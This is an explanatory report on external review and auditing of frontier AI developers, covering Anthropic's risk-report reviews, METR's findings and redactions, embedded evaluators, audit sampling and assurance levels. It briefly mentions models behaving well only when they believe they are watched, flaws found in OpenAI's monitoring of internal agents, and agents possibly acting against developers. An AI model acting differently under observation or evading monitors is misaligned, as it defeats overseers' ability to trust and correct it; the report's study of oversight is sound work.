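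Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it has to consult the board and get the trust's approval. Reviewers need experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and an understanding of how such tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it believes it is being trained or watched. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review and their managers can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The policy does not exclude friends or former colleagues, which matters in a field where many specialists know each other.

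The reviewers receive a nearly complete report, from which Anthropic may remove material only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. They also judge the redactions in the public version, including whether Anthropic's reasons for them are good and whether the redacted material bears on any disagreement. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days of receiving the report. They may not reveal confidential information such as a model's size or cost, but they are otherwise free to publish, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

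Reviewers have strong publication rights but limited access. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, but it does not promise interviews, logs or approval records. It may also divide the report among several reviewers, so that no single outsider reads all of it. In a mandatory review, reviewers could therefore show that Anthropic's argument is weak, but they would have little way to discover that a statement in it was false.

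### The threshold Anthropic met in November

By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had determined that it met the threshold for automated AI research, as Zinner found in the company's prospectus. This probably did not trigger a mandatory review by itself, because the review requirement applies to risk reports. The August report described models as of July 15, when Anthropic maintained that it had not reached the threshold. If Anthropic keeps to its schedule, the next report will come by mid-February 2027.

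It is also unclear which models would count as highly capable. The policy applies that term to individual models, but Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future ones. It could argue that none of the models in its next report has crossed the threshold, although the company as a whole has. If it accepts that one has, the remaining condition is heavy redaction, which Anthropic would find hard to deny given how much evidence it withheld from the public that autumn.

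A second gap concerns the separate analysis that Anthropic must produce within 30 days of finding that an internal model is much riskier than any it has analysed publicly. Section 3.6 refers only to risk reports, so the first public account of such a model could appear without outside review. Anthropic can still arrange a review voluntarily, but it is unclear whether it has done so since November.

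### METR's two reviews of the August report

Anthropic had not concluded in August that it had highly capable models, so it did not have to accept a review unless the trust asked for one. METR reviewed two sections of the report anyway.

| | October 20 review | November 5 review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated AI research |
| Evidence | The internal risk report | The private report, internal data and about fifteen staff interviews |
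| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic did | Suggested minor changes and redacted nothing | Made redactions; METR described those that mattered to its conclusions |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the first review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that they did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's check of the draft. That is reassuring about this review, but Anthropic had a right of veto. If it had blocked a critical review, the public might never have known that METR wrote one.

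For the second, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The project took eleven weeks, so the 30 days Anthropic allows for a mandatory review would have been too short for work of this depth.

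In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the research threshold, which they call an early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

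The private report was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought it was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

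METR is right about the wording. Anthropic had a basis for its public statement, since 1.97 is below the threshold of two and the company suspected the true figure was lower. But a 1.5% difference is far too small to measure. Readers of the public version learned that Anthropic was below its threshold but could not tell how close the decision was. Someone who read both versions could have noticed this without any interviews, so the private report alone can be a big improvement on the public one.

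A less favourable review came in May 2026, when METR examined the research section of Anthropic's previous risk report, in which the company argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and wrote an updated review to take account of the planned changes. The verdict is good evidence that METR will criticise a company on which it relies for access. It did not mean that the model was dangerous, since an argument can be inadequate even if its conclusion is true.

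### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Alongside the November review, the evaluators published their own estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

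Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

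The evaluators also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This share matters because one part of Anthropic's threshold compares its actual progress with the progress it would expect without AI's help. Suppose the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7, which is not enough to cross the threshold. If the rate rose to 3 instead, the rate without AI would be 1.4, so AI has multiplied it by about 2.1, which is enough. Even if the 80% estimate is right, whether Anthropic has crossed this part of the threshold depends on which acceleration within METR's believable range is correct.

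Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra judged from METR's published findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers who had seen the private evidence leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by July 15. Both views could be right, since Cotra was writing in November, but the public cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the later date and how much from the evidence Cotra had not seen.

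### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). These redactions concern the assessment of Anthropic's pace, not the review of the risk report. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

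Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

Keeping useful details from competitors is a better reason for redaction than avoiding embarrassment, and it is partly a safety reason. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing it could speed up companies that take less care. But Anthropic would also lose its lead, so outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a particular redaction. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it. Anthropic could reduce suspicion by having each redaction expire after a set period, perhaps a year, and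 then either releasing the material or explaining why competitors could still use it.

Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Midway through the project, it canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the cancellation does not suggest that the figures were bad. But the check was one of the few parts of the project in which METR would have examined the company's priorities instead of estimating its speed. METR disclosed the cancellation, which readers would not have known about if METR had published only a verdict.

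### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began to replace such one-off agreements with a standing arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic has given the team's six members company equipment and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

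*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The autumn reviews suggest that this power could matter more than the veto did. Anthropic had the right to block the October review entirely but left it untouched, probably because METR had seen only one document. In November, Anthropic had no stated right to block the findings, but METR had seen far more material that Anthropic wanted to protect. As evaluators get better access, they may be able to publish a smaller share of their evidence.

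Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave and assess whether they act as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about their release, talk directly to employees and report incidents, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

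Unlike METR, Accenture is paid by the company it evaluates. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and a damaging report on a leading AI company would not help it sell that service. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do this work. It has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

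In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and has social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR had already disclosed those ties and its use of a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges adds that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for financial auditors. In the November project, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

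Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors have legal authority, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. An evaluator without authority can still publish an unwelcome finding, as METR did in May and November. Six people cannot watch a company of Anthropic's size, so it matters whether they or Anthropic choose what they look at. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is itself discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic.

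### Arrangements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its pilot with METR and three other embedded assessors. Before the pilot, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the software that monitors its internal AI agents. They examined the system as it was on and before July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems that affected the system in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Embedded assessors could stay and test such repairs, whereas the public has to take the company's word for them once a visiting team leaves.

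In an earlier, lighter arrangement, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, and its answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading (METR's *Progress Report* (2025)). A checklist takes little effort and commits the company to specific answers, but unless someone checks those answers, they are still the company's own statements.

Google DeepMind's closest public equivalent is a pilot exercise that also involved Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers. METR tested internal models, read their step-by-step reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies controlled them. It then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence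 METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Unless METR noted otherwise, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions.

That statement is more useful to a reader than a promise of wide access, because it means that METR's public argument in the pilot was mostly complete, unlike the one in its November assessment of Anthropic. But the pilot covered only one month, from February 16 to March 16, so Google DeepMind could have changed its controls in April without METR knowing. METR also lists Amazon among the companies it has piloted such assessments with.

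### What a verdict is worth without its evidence

A reader who trusts METR learned from the November documents that Anthropic's public wording had hidden a close call, that the pace of Anthropic's research had probably doubled, and that its models as of July 15 were nonetheless unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Before METR's work, the public had only Anthropic's word on these points. METR had little to gain by questioning Anthropic's wording, so its criticism is easier to believe than its reassurance about catastrophe.

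The reader still relies on one team's judgement of the redacted evidence. METR states that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. The evaluators did not all agree on the main estimate either. Another team might have estimated 1.4 from the same material, and readers without access to it could not tell which team was wrong.

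Cotra raised this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), before the November documents appeared. Cotra thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role, but worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too early. Researchers have no agreed method of measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an evaluator could judge true or false. If evaluators rely on private judgement, other researchers cannot find the errors in their methods and the field cannot develop standards.

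This objection is strong for estimates of danger or speed but much weaker for many questions about human oversight. If an evaluator reports that an officer approved a model on June 3 and employees first used it on June 5, the public loses little by not seeing the log, because almost any competent person would read it the same way. Readers must trust that the evaluator is honest and saw the real log, but they do not need to trust the evaluator's judgement on a difficult scientific question.

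METR has mostly used its access for harder questions than whether managers approved each internal deployment in time. In the autumn it examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI that let it estimate Anthropic's pace. To check the approvals, it would have needed the approval records and a list of every internal deployment. The six people now working inside Anthropic could ask for both. They could then publish how many approvals they checked and how many were late or missing, without revealing anything that would help a competitor train a better model.

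## Auditing compliance with the written procedures

In a compliance audit, an outsider takes cases from a complete list of events and traces each one through the company's records to see whether staff followed the written procedures. The auditor doesn't need to judge how dangerous a model is. In May, by contrast, METR judged whether Anthropic's argument about risk was good enough.

In the earlier example, an imaginary developer's reviewers must decide on each request before a model is opened to more employees or gets a new permission, such as internet access. The developer reported 420 such requests in a year, of which staff reviewed 411 on time and six late, and missed three. It now hires an auditor to test those figures.

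### Listing the duties and defining a deviation

The auditor first determines which version of the procedure was in force on each date. If the developer changed the rule on July 1, the auditor judges actions before that date by the old wording and the rest by the new.

Next the auditor breaks the text into separate duties, because one paragraph can contain several. Anthropic's steps for approving a risk report are an example.

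| Duty | Record to ask for | What would count as a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff seek internal feedback on the draft | Dated requests and comments | Nobody asked for comments |
| The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the feedback and approve the report | The message that delivered the feedback, and both approvals | One approval is missing, or the feedback arrived afterwards |
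| They promptly share the decision, the report and the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The message to both bodies | The board received the report without the feedback |
| The board and the trust approve the report if comparisons with other developers' risks played a major role | Minutes of both votes | Either body did not vote |

Anthropic publishes only a few risk reports a year, so an auditor could check all of them. Sampling suits duties that arise hundreds or thousands of times, such as responding to alerts.

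Before seeing any dates, the auditor should decide the maximum number of days that counts as "promptly." If the auditor and the company discuss the limit after learning that one report took nine days to reach the board, they will be tempted to set it at ten so that the report complies.

Homewood and colleagues recommend translating whole frameworks in a similar way. The company, or a firm it hires, turns each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Controls for keeping a safety case accurate after a release, for example, might include two named monitors and a quarterly review of the threats. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls for each objective.

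Vague commitments are much easier to check once they are turned into specific controls, but a company can have an escalation protocol that nobody uses. An auditor of human oversight therefore has to test the controls and also check how individual events were handled. The auditor should also compare each control with the framework's original wording, since a company that writes its own controls can make them easy to meet.

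The auditor also needs a rule for missing records. If a request has no form on file, staff may have skipped the review, or done it and lost the form. Both are deviations when the procedure requires a record, but the auditor should count them separately. A refusal to hand over a record is more suspicious. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, in line with financial auditing standards. Otherwise a company could improve its result by withholding its worst files.

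### How many cases to check

The auditor now needs the list of events from the access system. The auditor might be able to read every file for 420 requests, but a large developer could have many thousands of alerts, so the auditor would draw a random sample.

Suppose the auditor checks *n* random cases and finds no deviation. If the true deviation rate is *p*, each case has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, and the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs that probability to be 5% or less, which means that

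*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a deviation rate of 5%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 cases.

| Deviation rate to rule out | Random cases needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of clean cases needed is roughly three divided by the deviation rate to be ruled out. The length of the list makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of it. With only 420 events, 189 clean cases would be enough to rule out five or more deviations, a rate of just over 1%.

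If the auditor finds one deviation among 59 cases, the true rate could be as high as 7.8% at the same level of confidence. An auditor who wants to rule out a deviation rate of 5% or more while allowing for one deviation has to check 93 cases. The auditor should choose between these plans before starting, because someone who keeps extending the sample until the result looks acceptable will pass some companies that ought to fail.

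The imaginary developer had nine late or missed reviews among its 420 events. A sample of 59 events would have a 75% chance of including at least one of the nine, but only a 37% chance of including any of the three missed reviews. So the auditor should check every especially important event, such as the first internal use of a new top model, and sample only the others. Ruling out a 5% failure rate also gives limited reassurance, since 5% of 420 is 21 events.

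### When the arithmetic fails

The calculation works only if every event had the same chance of selection. Suppose the developer skipped the review for 126 of the 420 events, or 30%. If it picked the sample itself, it could hand over 59 of the 294 clean files. A random sample of 59 would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing no deviations.

The company should give the auditor the full list of cases before the auditor draws a sample. The auditor can then ask for the sampled files at short notice, which leaves staff little time to fill in a missing form.

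A larger sample cannot make up for an incomplete list, because the auditor could read all 420 listed files, find no faults, and still miss events that nobody logged. To find those events, the auditor has to start from another record, such as account permissions, and check that each case in it appears on the list.

Whether an audit finds a gap can depend on which records the auditor samples. Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the contractor chats that The Next Web reported on. An auditor who sampled only the filters' log of screened conversations would never have seen those chats and might have concluded that the filters covered everything. If the chats made up at least one in twenty of all conversations, a random sample of 59 conversations from the full traffic would have had at least a 95% chance of including one.

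Even a perfect sample covers only the past. Krywko quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, as objecting that reviewing random AI conversations doesn't let people "anticipate new problems before they happen". Sampling approvals has the same limitation. A year of punctual reviews is decent evidence about next year only if the procedure, staff and workload stay much the same.

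### From the file to the people

For each sampled request, the auditor looks up when access opened, when the reviewer decided, what test results existed at the time, and whether the reviewer was independent of the model's team. These facts should come from different systems where possible. For example, a form might show that the reviewer approved a request at 10 a.m. on March 3, and only the access log would show that employees got the model at 4 p.m. on March 2, 18 hours before the required review.

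Auditors should check compliance themselves instead of accepting the company's own check. New York's comptroller rechecked companies that the city's inspectors had already reviewed and found many more potential problems than the inspectors had.

Reviewers can learn from interviews what the files leave out. Homewood and colleagues suggest walkthroughs, in which the reviewer watches an employee take a case from start to finish. They cite research showing that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. If a release would raise the company's value, employees who stand to gain may even agree among themselves to stay silent.

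The company can help with interviews by telling staff in writing what they may discuss. The auditor can interview people alone and choose them from those who worked on the sampled cases, so that colleagues have no reason to assume an interviewee has complained. Interviews are still poor evidence of how carefully somebody read a file ten months ago, so auditors need other tests for that.

Before finishing, the auditor lets the developer respond. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. For example, the developer might show that the access log in the March case used a different time zone. The auditor should list every finding that changed after the developer's comments and give the reason.

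The auditor then grades each deviation by what it allowed to happen. A missing explanation for a sound approval is minor. Opening a model 18 hours early is more serious, and it is much worse if employees spent weeks using a model that the reviewer later rejected. The auditor also looks for patterns, since six late reviews under one manager probably have a single cause that the company can fix.

The final report should give the versions applied, the source of the list, the sampling method, the number of cases, the deviations in each grade, and anything the auditor requested but did not receive. Most of this is safe to publish.

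### Minimalist and comprehensive reviews

Homewood and colleagues break the design of a review into six questions and outline three levels of ambition for each. Their scheme refers to the "Big Four" accounting firms, KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
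| What can they see? | Organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements | Also internal reports, approval emails and staff interviews | Also everyday communications, system logs and monitoring tools |
| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short set of controls | Against a detailed set of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | The public learns that a review took place | The public learns the overall result; key parties get a summary | The public gets a summary; key parties get detailed results |
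| What happens after a failure? | The company delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It does the same for a broader set of key areas |
| When does it happen? | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think that leading developers could manage a minimalist or middle-level review the first time. A minimalist review would do very little to verify human oversight, because organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to approve a model but give the reviewer no approvals to sample. In a middle-level review, the reviewer can trace approvals through emails and request tickets. Only a comprehensive review includes the system logs that would reveal events missing from the company's list. A company could fill this gap with little extra work by adding its access log to a middle-level review.

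Giving reviewers more access increases the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions such as supervised reading rooms and a record of every file the reviewer opens.

If audits follow an annual schedule, staff can behave better when they expect one. This matters less if the auditor samples from the whole year, because staff can't go back and review requests from earlier months on time. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by events such as a planned release, when extra care from staff would be most useful. They expect companies to resist these reviews because they could delay the release.

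### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how far the auditor relies on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this reliance. Many of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so some of their employers could benefit if the levels were widely adopted.

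| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | What it can find | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system; organisation chart, written statements, some interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Decision records, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across teams | Carelessness, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
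| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

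AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors can verify human oversight, because an AAL-1 audit cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and what its staff do. In one example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". They would be assuming that the company was not deceiving them and that the areas they sampled were representative. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

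At AAL-3, an audit's conclusion is very likely to be true, but a sceptic who thinks the company would cheat whenever it could should not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even that sceptic, and could support an agreement between the United States and China. In January, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for reaching both levels assumed that large investments would start soon.

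These assurance levels measure something different from the 95% in the sampling formula, which covers only the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample by chance. An auditor could check 299 cases, find no deviation, and get an excellent statistical result from a list that the company had falsified. A good audit report would therefore give both the sample size and the assurance level.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic this autumn, about as long as an AAL-2 audit takes, and the work involved similar interviews. However, Anthropic cancelled one of the planned checks, which an AAL-3 auditor would have had the authority to carry out. For the largest companies, the auditor's authority seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. Even a cost of several million dollars a year is small compared with what Anthropic expects to invest in embedded evaluation, though it could be prohibitive for a small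 developer.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. They suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, checking releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. For an approval procedure, the auditor could state that the result expires once the company adopts a new version or moves the decision to another team.

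### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, and that the pressure may be worse for small audit firms because one client can provide much of their income. Reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict, since companies tend to want respected auditors and an auditor can lose that respect by approving a company that later turns out to have cheated. But this incentive is weak if the audit report stays secret, because outsiders can't connect the auditor with the mistake.

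A fee that does not depend on the result is necessary but not enough, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that do not make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. In the meantime, a company could let a body that does not run the business choose its auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already approves the external reviewers of the company's risk reports, but Anthropic has not given the trust the same power over its procedural reviewer.

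An auditor's earlier consulting work for the company creates another conflict of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an assessor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if its firm helped design the controls it is testing. This could easily happen under Homewood and colleagues' scheme, in which a professional services firm may write the controls before the review. The company should hire a different firm for the audit. Brundage and colleagues add that people who move between an auditor and an AI company should observe a waiting period, and that auditors should disclose their financial ties.

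A narrow scope can make even an honest audit misleading. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. An auditor who looked at none of a developer's 420 internal requests could still correctly report that the developer had approved every public release on time. The published result should therefore state the audit's scope in its first line.

### Accreditation and technical skill

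AI companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31 under an agreement with the White House (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Three US states have also laid the legal groundwork for audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Demand for audits is growing faster than agreement on who is qualified to conduct them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes many open questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

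Desai proposes borrowing from the assurance profession, which has spent decades developing standards for competence, independence and quality control in finance, cybersecurity and privacy. In accreditation, an outside body confirms that an auditor meets such standards. Desai points out that the White House agreement does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, so two companies could satisfy it with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain if accreditation became a condition for the work, but the agreement does lack these definitions.

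The argument for using technical evaluators is that they can catch errors an accountant would probably miss. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways specialists can check a company's safety tests. They can rerun a test, which sometimes exposes mistakes in the original or shows that small changes in wording alter the result. They can examine whether the test measures the right thing, since a biology quiz may measure textbook knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon. They can also review the company's reasoning from the results to the decision to release.

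The forum has its own interests, because its members are the companies under assessment, and it describes them as choosing when and how deeply assessors get involved. It explicitly leaves out broader auditing and regulatory compliance, so its argument is about judging the evidence for a decision. Much of Desai's argument is about whether the auditor is competent and impartial, which means the two conflict less than they first appear to.

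Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and give evaluation firms such as METR the opposite ratings, so they favour combining the two. Accountants can trace an approval as well as engineers can, but an engineer is more likely to know where else in the company's systems a model might be running without a request on file. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role without one. At a company like OpenAI, that would require a very large team, which seems excessive for checking whether approvals came on time.

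Accreditation could cover technical skill. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, plus an independent body to hold auditors to account, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. They worry that audits could turn into box-ticking, especially if accreditation comes before anyone has worked out what a good audit involves. Desai describes an early arrangement that pairs accountants' examinations of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter.

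### Whether any developer has completed a review

Homewood and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to third-party compliance reviews. Anthropic's reviews are due roughly once a year, so the first should have taken place by now.

No developer, including Anthropic, was known by early December 2026 to have published a report of a completed third-party review. On May 26, Anthropic's policy page described the company's own 2024 review but did not mention a third-party one. Anthropic may still have kept its promise, since it never undertook to publish the result and could have commissioned a review privately or mentioned one in a longer document. It is also unclear whether G42 has carried out its review.

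Anthropic's promised yearly schedule matches the comprehensive level in Homewood and colleagues' options, but on disclosure the promise falls below even their minimalist level, because Anthropic has not committed to telling the public that a review took place. It also has not said that it would delay anything if the reviewer found a breach, or which records the reviewer would see. Anthropic could therefore keep the promise with either a review of organisation charts and signed statements or a thorough audit of sampled decisions, and the public would not know which it had chosen.

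Secrecy about the details would be normal in other industries. Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies often advertise a security certificate but show the full audit report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. They also note that nuclear plants disclose that a peer review took place but keep its findings private. Anthropic already holds an outside certificate for information security. But in these cases outsiders at least know that somebody did the review, and with a security certificate they also know which standard the company met.

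## Testing whether human review is real

An auditor may find that the right person signed every request on time and still not know whether anyone read the files. To learn more, an outsider has to examine how the reviewers work and then give them cases that a careful person would refuse.

### Doctors who signed without reading

Health insurance provides a well-documented example of an empty review. In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that an algorithm at the insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the test did not match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending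 an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and did not deny anyone care. But it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, and its reply would be more persuasive if it had given its own figure for the time doctors spent.

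An outsider could have spotted the problem from the number of denials alone. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Assuming 40 working days of seven hours, that doctor had about eight seconds per claim, even with no other duties. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared, which gave them a reason to hurry.

### What the records can reveal

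An auditor of an AI developer can look for similar signs, though each could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Record to ask for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions take seconds | When the reviewer opened the file and when they decided | The case was simple |
| Reviewers handle hundreds of cases a day | Daily totals and staff rotas | Most cases are routine |
| Reviewers almost never refuse | Each reviewer's decisions and reasons | Teams fix problems before they ask |
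| Reviewers saw only a summary | The file as it looked on the day | The summary contained everything that mattered |
| Refused requests soon go through | Later requests for the same model or permission | The team fixed the fault |
| AI drafted the reviewer's reasons | The draft and the reviewer's edits | The reviewer checked the draft and agreed |

Several signs together are more worrying than one. Comparing reviewers who do the same job also helps. The imaginary developer's reviewers refused 17 of 417 requests, or about 4%. If the company assigned requests at random and everyone applied the same standard, a reviewer who handled 100 of them would have less than a 2% chance of refusing none.

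Override rates, the share of decisions that somebody later reverses, are harder to interpret. US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, according to PBS News Hour. An insurer could therefore make many mistakes and reverse very few. Appeals were more common in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans. Customers contested about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to a congressional letter cited by ProPublica. These refusals were separate from the claims that doctors had denied in batches. The figures imply that about 16% of all the refusals were overturned, but not that 80% were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

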